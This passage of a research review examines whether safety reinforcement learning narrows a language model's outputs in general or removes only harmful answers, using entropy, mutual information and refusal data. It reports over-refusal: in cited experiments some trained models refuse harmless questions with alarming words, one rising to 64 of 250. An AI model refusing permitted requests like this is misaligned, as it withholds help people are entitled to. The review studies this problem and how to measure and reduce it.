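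Training can also change the proportions among good answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* simulates a small network with shared weights that chooses among actions, several of which are correct. The simulation computes expected rewards exactly, which rules out sampling noise. With ordinary KL penalties, the network still either lost accuracy or drifted from its original proportions among the correct actions. The cause could be the shared weights or the path of training, since ordinary gradient updates favour answers that are already common.

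The same researchers tested a penalty that applies only to changes among correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on general chat. Without a penalty, chat training lowered the model's mathematics score. The narrower penalty prevented 75% of that drop, compared with 26% for the ordinary penalty. This was not safety training, but the method could carry over to it. A developer could penalise changes among safe responses and leave training free to remove the harmful ones.

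A toy model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* illustrates how far training can end up from the ideal policy when the model cannot represent it. The model writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, and the nine of 27 sequences whose first and last tokens match are valid. Each token depends only on the one before it, so the model has no record of the first token when it writes the last. At β = 0.2, the value in the compliance example, 97 per cent of the probability ended up on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, 97 per cent was on just one sequence. A model that could represent the ideal policy also collapsed when β was very small, because early updates drove it towards one valid sequence. Starting from the result of a run with a moderate β reduced the collapse.

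A large language model is far more flexible than this toy model, but it probably also learns one stock refusal more easily than a full range of safe responses in their original proportions. The same pressure could therefore affect a safety run with a small β.

### The experiment on reflection words

Jia and colleagues provide the most direct experimental evidence for targeted suppression. They applied two kinds of safety training to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both using prompts from STAR-1, a set of about a thousand safety examples with written reasoning. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate the STAR-1 responses. In safety RL, the model wrote its own responses, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored them, and REINFORCE++ updated the model. Because the prompts were the same, differences between the two resulting models come from the training method and its targets.

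The safety tests were AttaQ, which a separate reward model scored, and AIR-Bench, which covers 314 kinds of risk and measures how often a model refuses. The reasoning tests were three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Measure | Original model | Supervised training | Safety RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttaQ safety score | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
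| AIR-Bench safety score | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 49.2% | 47.5% | 49.7% |
| MATH500 accuracy | 92.0% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| AIME24 accuracy | 46.3% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| AIME25 accuracy | 30.5% | 31.9% | 32.1% |
| Entropy on AttaQ | 0.24 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Entropy on AIME24 | 3.12 bits | 2.73 bits | 3.00 bits |

The entropy figures are averages at the words "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". All three versions were teacher-forced on the original model's passages. The choice of words draws on research in mathematical reasoning that treats high-entropy tokens as forks between lines of thought.

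They conclude that safety RL reduced branching in unsafe reasoning and preserved exploration in mathematics. In a sample response that fits this conclusion, the trained model is asked for ways to get back at a classmate. It reasons about how to decline kindly, then suggests talking to a friend, relative or counsellor. One example cannot show how varied the model's safe responses are, but it does show that the model can still do more than refuse after training.

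The safety gains also appeared in other models. On Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, safety RL raised the AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.81 and the AIR-Bench score from 0.40 to 0.58. Accuracy rose by about one point on AIME24 and fell by about one point on GPQA-Diamond. But Jia and colleagues measured entropy only on the 7B model, so the claim about branching depends on that model alone.

### Does the entropy table show selective suppression?

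Whether safety training appears to close only the harmful branches depends on how the fall in entropy is measured. Entropy fell by 62 per cent on AttaQ and 4 per cent on AIME24, which looks highly selective. In bits, however, the two falls are nearly equal, and the number of effective choices fell more on AIME24, by about 0.7 compared with 0.12 on AttaQ. Entropy on AttaQ started at only 0.24 bits, which makes the percentage fall larger but also limits how far it could fall in absolute terms.

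A fairer test compares the measured changes with what an untargeted change would have done. The simplest untargeted change acts like a lower sampling temperature, stretching every gap between logits by the same factor. Suppose the original model chose between two tokens at each AttaQ position, with probabilities of 96 and 4 per cent. Reducing entropy from 0.24 to 0.09 bits would then require a factor of about 1.4. For mathematics, suppose each token's probability is a fixed fraction of that of the token ranked above it. Stretching the gaps by 1.4 would then remove about 0.5 bits of entropy, four times the measured loss.

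Other assumptions shrink this difference. If the unlikely alternatives on AttaQ were spread over 50 tokens, a factor of 1.14 would be enough, and mathematics would lose about 0.2 bits, or less if its distribution were flatter. The result therefore somewhat favours selective suppression, but confirming it would require the full distributions, and the published figures are averages.

The comparison with supervised training gives firmer support. Supervised training removed 0.12 bits of entropy on AttaQ and 0.39 on AIME24, while safety RL removed slightly more on AttaQ and less than a third as much on AIME24. Safety RL was clearly the more selective method on this model, but it was not fully selective, because it still removed some entropy on mathematics.

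Jia and colleagues link the supervised model's lower entropy on AIME24 to worse reasoning, but the model's scores don't fit that explanation well. It scored slightly higher than the original model on both AIME24 and AIME25, and its only clear drop was on GPQA-Diamond, where they did not measure entropy. Safety RL also lowered entropy on AIME24, yet accuracy there rose by 3.2 points, or about one problem on a 30-problem test. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's outputs are still as varied as before.

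Low entropy on AttaQ doesn't show that a model is safe either. The original model averaged 0.24 bits at these words while scoring 0.37 for safety. Its next word was nearly certain even though many of its answers were harmful, so training had few branches to close at these positions. Most of the safety gain probably came from changing which continuation was most likely, or from changes elsewhere in the response.

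The test passages are another reason for doubt, because a model that has learned to decline early may never write anything like them. The results therefore don't establish how varied the model's own responses to harmful requests are.

The numbers are also imprecise. Jia and colleagues give averages to two decimal places, without uncertainty intervals, for four chosen words in one model. One of those words, "but", is common and often doesn't signal a change of plan. The falls on AttaQ and AIME24 differ by 0.03 bits, and rounding alone could put the true difference anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. A different set of words or a second training run could plausibly reverse which fall is larger.

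The experiment also did not test over-refusal. AIR-Bench rewards refusals, and none of the other benchmarks includes harmless requests that look dangerous. A model that had become quicker to refuse anything suspicious could have produced the same scores. The pass-or-fail argument does not rule this out, because Skywork-Reward-V2 gives graded scores for general quality.

### Low entropy as the safety reward

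*Safety Instincts* builds on the link between low entropy and safety by using low entropy as the reward. To test whether the link exists, the researchers first ran 1,000 adversarial harmful requests on four instruction-tuned models, separated the safe responses from the harmful ones, and averaged token entropy within each response. They then trained the models to produce low-entropy responses, a method they call Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL). The defence rate below is the share of harmful requests a model withstood, averaged over 20 types of attack.

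| Model | Entropy of safe responses | Entropy of harmful responses | Defence rate before SIRL | Defence rate after SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Safe responses had lower average entropy than harmful ones in all four models. This supports the view that safety training closes only the harmful branches, because it means policy entropy can fall substantially just from harmful responses becoming rarer. A model with the entropies of Llama-3.1-8B that complies with 30 per cent of harmful requests would have an average entropy of 0.68. If compliance dropped to 0.3 per cent, the average would fall by 30 per cent, to 0.48, even if safe responses stayed just as varied.

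The entropies of safe and harmful responses overlap considerably, though. Their averages differ by 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen harmful response has higher entropy than a randomly chosen safe one only 66 to 76 per cent of the time. Safe responses therefore tend to have lower entropy, but entropy is an unreliable way to tell whether a single response is safe.

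SIRL uses GRPO with four responses per prompt, and the reward for each response is the negative of its average token entropy. No classifier checks whether the responses are safe. The reported models were trained for 30 steps on about 15,000 prompts. For comparison, training with a conventional safety reward model gave defence rates between 87.8 and 96.0 per cent.

The four models mostly kept their general abilities. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, changed by between −0.8 and +2.2 points. A more severe and less selective loss of variety might have done more damage, but accuracy tests like this one measure whether a model can find one right answer and provide little evidence of how many good answers it can still produce.

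To check whether the direction of the reward mattered, the researchers also trained models to produce high-entropy responses. The defence rate fell from 84.3 to 72.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.7 to 76.3 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B. Random rewards changed it by less than one point. Changing entropy therefore changes safety in these models. But rewarding high entropy also cut MATH-500 accuracy, from 49.0 to 45.3 per cent on Llama and from 66.3 to 56.2 per cent on Qwen, so some of the drop in safety may be due to responses getting worse in general.

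SIRL's success complicates the case for targeted suppression. Its reward directly favours narrow distributions and contains no information about harm. It improved safety because refusals were already among these models' least uncertain responses. Falling entropy and rising safety in another safety run, as Jia and colleagues found, therefore do not show that the training was selective.

### When confidence is a poor guide

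The same design should fail on a model whose harmful responses have low entropy. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), minimising entropy helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence tracks correctness. Aligned chat models seem to meet the safety equivalents of both conditions. The original model in Jia and colleagues' experiment might not, since it had low entropy at reflection words and a poor safety score.

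Training can also weaken the link between confidence and quality. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at critical tokens during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, separately for right and wrong answers. Both started at about 1.6 and declined, but entropy in wrong answers dropped faster and ended lower, so the model finished training more certain at those tokens when it was wrong. If safety RL had a similar effect, the harmful responses that survived training could be the ones the model gave most confidently, and SIRL's reward would not discourage them.

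*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every method it tested that rewards a model's own confidence or agreement among its answers. These rewards amplify the model's initial preferences, which helps at first, where those preferences are right. Later, accuracy drops even as the reward keeps rising.

SIRL followed a similar course. Performance on AMC, another set of mathematics problems, first improved and then declined as the models grew more conservative, and they sometimes refused benign questions. The best balance came at around 20 to 30 steps. Further training added little safety and increased the risk of over-refusal. *Safety Instincts* treats this as a question of when to stop training, but the pattern also fits general narrowing. A reward for certainty still applies after the harmful responses have nearly gone, and by then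 the responses left to narrow are harmless.

The strength of the KL penalty, β, had a similar effect. With β at 0.0001, Llama-3.1-8B reached a defence rate of 99.7 per cent but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 3.7 points on HumanEval, a programming test. With β at 0.001, it reached 99.1 per cent with no loss on either. Closing harmful branches therefore did not require the wider damage, since almost all the safety gain was available without it.

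### Safety or a practised refusal

Low entropy might indicate a safe judgement, or just a sentence the model has practised many times. *Safety Instincts* itself attributes the entropy gap to practice, because safety training rehearses a limited set of refusal templates and a model that follows one has few choices left at each word. The researchers found the lowest entropy at terms that refuse or name a risk, such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and the highest at words that signal compliance, such as "sure".

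The published examples look much like templates. After SIRL, all three responses decline the request in one sentence and offer help with something else in another. One of the scoring methods counts a response as a refusal if it begins with a stock phrase, so a learned template would automatically pass. Language models acting as judges ranked the training methods similarly, so the safety gains are not illusory, but the defence rate does not measure whether a model keeps several ways to decline, explain or redirect.

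In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each safe response in a training set into a stock refusal, such as an apology, and the reasons for refusing. They trained one version of each model on the full responses and another on only the reasons, and gave both the same general instruction data. They used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, and started from base models without earlier chat tuning.

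Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 per cent of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench, whether it was trained on full responses, which included stock refusals, or on the reasons alone. On MaliciousInstruct, it complied with 2 per cent of requests when trained with the stock refusals and 6 per cent when trained without them. Across four tests with adversarial wording, the averages were 21 and 20 per cent respectively. The stock refusals added little or nothing to safety, but they lowered the entropy of the first token on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On one set of these harmless prompts, the model trained on full responses complied with 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the model trained on reasons alone.

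Kim and Kim then replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase with no safety content. The model still complied with only 44 per cent of the same harmless prompts. Compliance rose to 55 per cent with 15 different wordings of the refusal. A fixed opening seems to encourage the model to react to alarming words in a request, whatever the opening means. Varied openings weaken this tendency without removing it.

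Safety RL could strengthen a model's existing habit of apologising when it refuses. GRPO reinforces the apology along with the decision to refuse, and SIRL favours the apology even more directly because practised words have the lowest entropy. In Kim and Kim's experiment, two models were nearly equally safe but differed in first-token entropy because they had learned different wording. Part of the low entropy in safe responses may therefore come from a phrase that a model could lose without becoming less safe.

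## The case that token entropy cannot tell the two apart

Policy entropy on harmful prompts combines how often a model refuses, how varied its refusals are and how varied its harmful answers are. Safety RL can change all three at once. On the sceptical view, a fall in entropy cannot show whether training removed only harmful answers or made the model's outputs less varied in general, because very different changes can produce the same fall.

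Token entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible next tokens, not on which token has which probability. If a model opens with "Sorry" 90 per cent of the time and "Sure" 10 per cent of the time, its token entropy at that position is 0.47 bits, and swapping the two figures leaves it unchanged. Entropy is also zero whether a model always refuses in the same words or always complies in the same words.

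Low entropy can even mean that a model has broken down. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded low token entropy during training on programming problems, much as *Safety Instincts* did to make chat models safer. In one run, accuracy peaked at 15.8 per cent after 20 steps and then fell to 8.3 per cent. By then entropy was about 0.007, and the model was producing degenerate text until it reached its maximum length.

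### The same fall from two different changes

Each response either complies or refuses, so its probability is the probability of its kind, k, times its probability within that kind: p(y) = p(k) p(y | k). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over responses gives the chain rule:

H(response) = H(comply or refuse) + Σ p(k) H(response | k)

Total entropy is thus the uncertainty about whether the model complies, plus the average variety within each kind of response.

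Suppose a model complies with 30 per cent of harmful requests. Its refusals have 2 bits of entropy, equivalent to four equally likely texts, and its compliant answers have 6 bits, equivalent to 64. The total is 0.88 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.08 bits. Training could then change the model in either of these ways:

| | Before training | Targeted suppression | General narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 30% | 1% | 30% |
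| Entropy of the choice to comply or refuse | 0.88 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Entropy within refusals | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Entropy within compliant answers | 6 bits | 6 bits | 3 bits |
| Total entropy | 4.08 bits | 2.12 bits | 2.13 bits |

Targeted suppression makes the model thirty times less likely to comply but leaves its refusals as varied as before. General narrowing doesn't change how likely the model is to comply, but it reduces its four ways of refusing to the equivalent of 1.4. Total token entropy differs by 0.01 bits between the two cases.

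The size of the fall is also a poor measure of how much safer the model became. In the targeted case, 0.80 of the 1.96 bits lost come from the choice to comply or refuse. The other 1.16 bits are lost because refusals, which are less varied, replace compliant answers. If compliant answers had only 2 bits of entropy, like the refusals, the same improvement in safety would lower the total by 0.80 bits. If refusals had 4 bits and compliant answers had 0 bits, the total would rise by 0.36 bits. The models in *Safety Instincts* had less entropy per token in safe responses than in harmful ones, so entropy is more likely to fall than rise in models like them.

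Training logs usually report entropy per token, so response length also affects the figure. Suppose refusals are 50 tokens long and compliant answers are 500. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.022 bits per token before training, 0.039 after targeted suppression and 0.012 after general narrowing. Entropy per token rises in the model that became safer because most of its responses are now short refusals. If all responses were equally long, both changes would roughly halve entropy per token.

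The chain rule also suggests a solution. A researcher who sorts the responses into refusals and compliant answers can report each term separately, and the two cases then look completely different. But the token probabilities alone do not supply those labels, so a person or another model has to read and judge the responses.

### How often models waver

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often real models switch between refusing and complying. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 responses to each prompt, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the chat model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts received more than one label.

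For most prompts, then, the model seemed to settle on one kind of response, and nearly all the variety was within that kind. But 20 samples can easily miss a rare harmful response. If a model complies 1 per cent of the time, all 20 responses will be refusals in 82 per cent of cases. Some of the switching between kinds was also spurious. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging changed the labels of 5 to 12 per cent of prompts.

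Responses were inconsistent mainly on certain subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89 per cent of copyright requests were unstable and none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A test set with more copyright requests would therefore produce a higher measure of uncertainty about whether to comply, even if the model had not changed.

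Temperature provides a simple test of whether entropy and safety move together. Lowering it narrows the model's output artificially, by sharpening every distribution alike. If low entropy itself made models safer, compliance should have been lowest at temperature zero. Larsen found the lowest rate, 3.0 per cent, at 1.0, the highest temperature tested. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may have produced less coherent answers that failed to help, but even then the change in compliance would not reflect better judgement about harm.

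### Harm too rare to move the average

Training can also make a model much safer with almost no effect on entropy. Suppose it cuts the probability of a harmful branch from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The entropy of the choice between that branch and everything else falls by only about 0.011 bits, from 0.0114 to 0.0002. The chance of seeing the harmful branch at least once in 1,000 samples falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

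A trivial change in wording can lower entropy by the same amount. If a model chooses evenly between two safe refusals and training shifts the odds to about 56 to 44, entropy also falls by about 0.011 bits. Even if harmful answers had 4 bits more entropy than refusals, the hundredfold cut would remove only another 0.004 bits. Spread over a 200-token response, the whole drop is less than 0.0001 bits per token, too small to show in figures with two decimal places, such as those from the AttaQ experiment.

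Branches this rare do occur in models that seem safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests with no adversarial wording. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples each |
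|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These counts are reliable only if the automatic judge is very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark about 63 per cent of requests by mistake. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers, but it could be less reliable on other models' answers.

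Rare branches matter because companies deploy models at large scale. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million harmful output occurs about once a day on average. Such a branch raises the entropy of the choice by only about 0.00002 bits. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds that small risks can build up across many different queries even when no single query is especially risky. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), tests that simulate deployment with realistic prompts also lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

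Averaging over tokens can also hide common choices. *DLER* (2025) measured token entropy in three reasoning models on contest mathematics problems. In each model, most tokens had low entropy and a small share had high entropy. If a single token in a 200-token response determines whether the model complies, the 0.88 bits of uncertainty in the earlier example add only 0.004 bits to the per-token average.

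Average token entropy can also fall while highly uncertain tokens become more common. Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this in a model that reads both images and text and was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Between steps 140 and 220, its average token entropy fell steadily, but tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more common. In safety RL, a model could likewise become more certain about most of its wording but less certain at the few points where a harmful branch begins. The falling average would then look like evidence that training had closed branches.

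### Variety within a prompt and dependence on the prompt

Policy entropy measures variation among responses to the same prompt, not variation between prompts. Suppose two models each comply with 10 per cent of harmful requests. One has a 10 per cent chance of complying with each prompt. The other complies every time with the same tenth of the prompts and never with the rest. The choice to comply or refuse adds 0.47 bits to policy entropy in the unpredictable model and nothing in the consistent one. Both do the same amount of harm on average, but anyone who finds the prompts the consistent model complies with gets help every time.

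Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use a formula that separates these two kinds of variation. They study models trained to act as agents, which take a series of steps towards a goal and write out their reasoning at each one:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt, including everything that has happened so far, and Z is the model's reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning for a given prompt, which policy entropy tracks. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, meaning how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt produced it. Combining high and low values of each gives four regimes:

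| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy within a prompt** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Low entropy within a prompt** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

In template collapse, a model still produces varied text for each prompt, but the text no longer depends much on the prompt. Entropy stays high, so a developer who watches only the entropy curve sees nothing wrong. In compressed reasoning, the model gives nearly the same response each time a prompt is repeated, but the response suits that prompt.

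The distinction matters for safety because a good model has to respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one is certain about whether to comply with any given prompt, and so is a model that refuses everything. But on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the mutual information between the prompt and the choice to comply is 1 bit for the first model and zero for the second.

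To estimate mutual information, Wang and colleagues calculate how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. Under complete template collapse, that would happen only by chance, or 1.6 per cent of the time in a batch of 64.

### Template collapse under stable entropy

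Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and several other models on seven tasks: two grid games, two kinds of mathematics problem, web search, online shopping and programming. None of them is a safety task. Without any countermeasure, the estimate of mutual information fell early in training, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high and spiked.

They then varied the strength of the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and a filter on training prompts, and compared the resulting runs. Mutual information had a modest rank correlation with success, up to +0.39, while entropy had a weaker one, from −0.11 to −0.14.

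In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They sorted the prompts into quarters by how much the rewards varied among sampled attempts, then trained a separate model on each quarter.

| Reward variation in the training prompts | Success rate | Mutual information estimate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
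| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The models trained on the highest and lowest quarters ended with similar entropy, but one succeeded almost twice as often as the other. Mutual information ranked the models correctly except for the two weakest, which differed only slightly.

Their explanation is that the model learns little from a prompt when all its attempts score about the same. The reward's contribution to an update is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus have about the same strength on every prompt, so they dominate the update when rewards barely vary, and neither encourages reasoning that fits the prompt.

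A pass-or-fail safety score would create the same conditions. If a model responds safely with probability p, the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the responses are safe and about 0.1 when 99 per cent are. These experiments did not test whether safety RL then leads to template collapse.

Adding an entropy bonus might not help. The change in mutual information equals the change in overall variety minus the change in variety within a prompt. If the bonus mostly adds random variation to each prompt's responses, variety within a prompt rises more than overall variety, and mutual information falls.

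Mutual information does not always track success either. In another Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on only the best and worst attempts at each prompt. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent even though the mutual information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In a comparison of filters, two runs had almost the same mutual information, 0.89 and 0.91, and similar entropy, 1.47 and 1.65. Their success rates were 44 and 16 per cent, and the weaker run later collapsed.

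Mutual information is also harder to interpret in safety training. A model that gives every dangerous request the same polite refusal has low mutual information across those requests, which may be what its developer wants. The measure is more informative on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, where a low value would mean that the model treats them alike.

### Harmful answers that grow more varied

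The sceptical case also applies to rising entropy, with evidence from safety RL. Chen and colleagues name two failures of GRPO on harmful prompts. In advantage collapse, safety scores are identical, so the reward gives training no direction. In unsafe diversification, harmful answers persist and grow more varied.

Neither low entropy nor a lack of learning signal distinguishes a model that has learned to refuse from one that has barely begun. If each response is safe with probability p, a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe responses with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is 34 per cent when p is 0.05 and 8 per cent when p is 0.01. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a model that is safe 99 per cent of the time and one that is safe 1 per cent of the time both get a useful comparison from only 8 per cent of groups. The choice to comply or refuse also has the same entropy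 in both models, 0.08 bits.

In the preliminary runs by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses. If every prompt had been equally difficult, this would mean the model responded safely only about 8 per cent of the time. In practice, it probably handled some prompts well and failed almost completely on others.

That leaves the KL penalty and the entropy bonus to shape the failing prompts. Chen and colleagues show that, if every response within reach is unsafe and earns the same reward, the best policy is

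π∗(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here λ_KL is the strength of the KL penalty and λ_H the strength of the entropy bonus. Both are set to 1, so α is 0.5 and each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. Suppose a model has three harmful answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The new probabilities are about 70, 22 and 7 per cent. Entropy more than doubles, from 0.52 to 1.12 bits, although every answer is still harmful.

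The theorem leaves out one way an entropy bonus could help. If the answer with 1 per cent probability were a safe refusal, the same flattening would raise it to about 7 per cent. The share of groups with both safe and unsafe responses would then rise from 8 to about 46 per cent, giving GRPO more groups to learn from. Extra variety is therefore useful or harmful depending on whether it makes a safe response likely enough to be sampled.

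Chen and colleagues also used a measure other than token entropy. They sampled equal numbers of unsafe responses and calculated a normalised semantic entropy, but do not explain how they grouped responses with the same meaning. Because they left out safe responses, their measure corresponds most closely to the chain rule's term for variety within compliant answers. Their finding does not show that total policy entropy rose.

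Total entropy could stay almost level. Suppose the example model's compliance rate falls from 30 to 25 per cent and the entropy of its compliant answers rises from 6 to 7 bits. Total entropy then falls only from 4.08 to 4.06 bits, so the curve would hide both a small improvement in safety and a growing range of harmful answers.

When Chen and colleagues added their safe example responses to a filtered version of GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 24 to 50 per cent. Of the four versions they compared, the complete method also had the lowest semantic entropy among unsafe responses. Lower entropy accompanied greater safety in that experiment, but they measured that entropy on responses a judge had already labelled unsafe.

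### Entropy as a cheap alarm

Defenders of token entropy can accept all of this and still find it useful. Training software already computes the probabilities, so recording entropy takes almost no extra computation and requires no judge. A developer can use it to detect that something about a model has changed, then sample responses to find out what.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the median token entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat responses and 1.74 nats on web text without the chat format. A shift in the test material towards unfamiliar text could therefore hide any plausible effect of safety training. To measure a change in the model, a developer has to keep the prompts, chat format and sampling settings fixed, and either keep the text fixed too or check that response length and style have not changed.

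Kim and Kim used this kind of control in their experiment on stock refusals. They drew 250 prompts from each dataset with a fixed random seed and measured entropy only at the first token of the response. Every version of a model therefore received the same prompts, with none of its own output in the context, so a difference in entropy could be traced to the responses used in training.

Comparing entropy on similar prompts can reveal what a model was trained on. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that entropy collapses more on problems that a model was rewarded for solving during reinforcement learning than on comparable new ones. A similar comparison in safety RL could show whether entropy fell more on the training prompts than on new harmful requests, but not whether the responses the model stopped giving were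 harmful.

Entropy can also help locate the mistake in a failed response. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) examined failed attempts at computer terminal tasks and marked the passages that caused the failures. Of these passages, 72 per cent were above the 80th percentile of entropy for their attempt, compared with 20 per cent of random passages of the same length. A reviewer could therefore start with the most uncertain passages. But these attempts had already failed, so the result doesn't show whether entropy can reveal that a response contains a mistake. A reviewer could also miss a harmful path that the model follows with confidence.

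What low entropy indicates depends on the task. Skywork AI used entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" to choose between versions of its model during training. Versions with higher entropy at these words scored better on a test of reasoning across many subjects, and Skywork AI interpreted low entropy there as a sign that a model was only imitating the style of reasoning. In the AttaQ experiment, low entropy at nearly the same words was interpreted as a sign that the model had stopped considering harmful lines of reasoning. These interpretations could both be right, since one concerns solving problems and the other concerns harmful requests. But a safety-trained model that only recites a familiar passage about caution would also have low entropy at those words, and only its responses could show whether it had become safer.

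## Whether the narrowing reaches harmless requests

The readings first predict different results on harmless requests. If safety RL only suppresses harmful responses, a model should answer harmless requests as it did before, because the ideal policy matches the reference model wherever all responses earn the same reward. If training narrows the model in general, its answers to harmless requests should change too. There are already signs of general narrowing. SIRL's models sometimes refused benign questions late in training, and RLVR lowered entropy outside its training domain. Refusal counts provide the clearest evidence, but a model can also lose variety without refusing anything.

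### Plain GRPO on four models

Chen and colleagues used plain GRPO to make four reasoning models safer. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose 250 harmless questions contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Their reasoning score averages accuracy on three math problem sets and GPQA.

| Model | Harmful responses on HarmBench | Over-refusal on XSTest | Average reasoning accuracy |
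|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 0.4% → 2.0% | 76.1% → 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 1.2% → 6.4% | 69.2% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 25.6% | 67.7% → 63.3% |

The 8B DeepSeek model went from refusing one of the 250 harmless questions to refusing 64. It also lost accuracy on all four reasoning tests, with the largest drop on AIME24, from 47.5 to 37.9 per cent. This suggests that the suppression was not limited to harmful requests.

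Over-refusal barely changed in the Qwen models, but training had also changed them less. Across the four models, larger drops in harmful responses on HarmBench came with larger rises in over-refusal. Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's harmful responses from 8 to 32 per cent on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, so the model's unchanged over-refusal is weak evidence that training was selective. Two model families are also too few to show whether the family or the size of the safety gain matters more.

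A large safety gain doesn't have to come with over-refusal, though. On Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues' full method cut harmful responses on HarmBench to 4.0 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for plain GRPO, and over-refusal ended at 1.2 per cent.

### Separate rewards and penalties for harmless prompts

To find out which parts of their method mattered, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B without some of them. All the versions below use a filter that keeps the sampled responses whose advantages differ most.

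| Version | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 24.3% | 10.2% |
| Filter and safe example responses | 49.7% | 14.4% |
| The same, with a KL penalty on benign prompts | 50.3% | 7.8% |
| The same, with separate rewards for benign prompts | 50.3% | 6.6% |
| The same, with both | 50.6% | 1.2% |

The 14.4 per cent came from the researchers' additions, since plain GRPO reached only 2.0 per cent on this model. The safe examples made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless questions. The penalty and the separate rewards each removed about half of that over-refusal, and together they removed nearly all of it.

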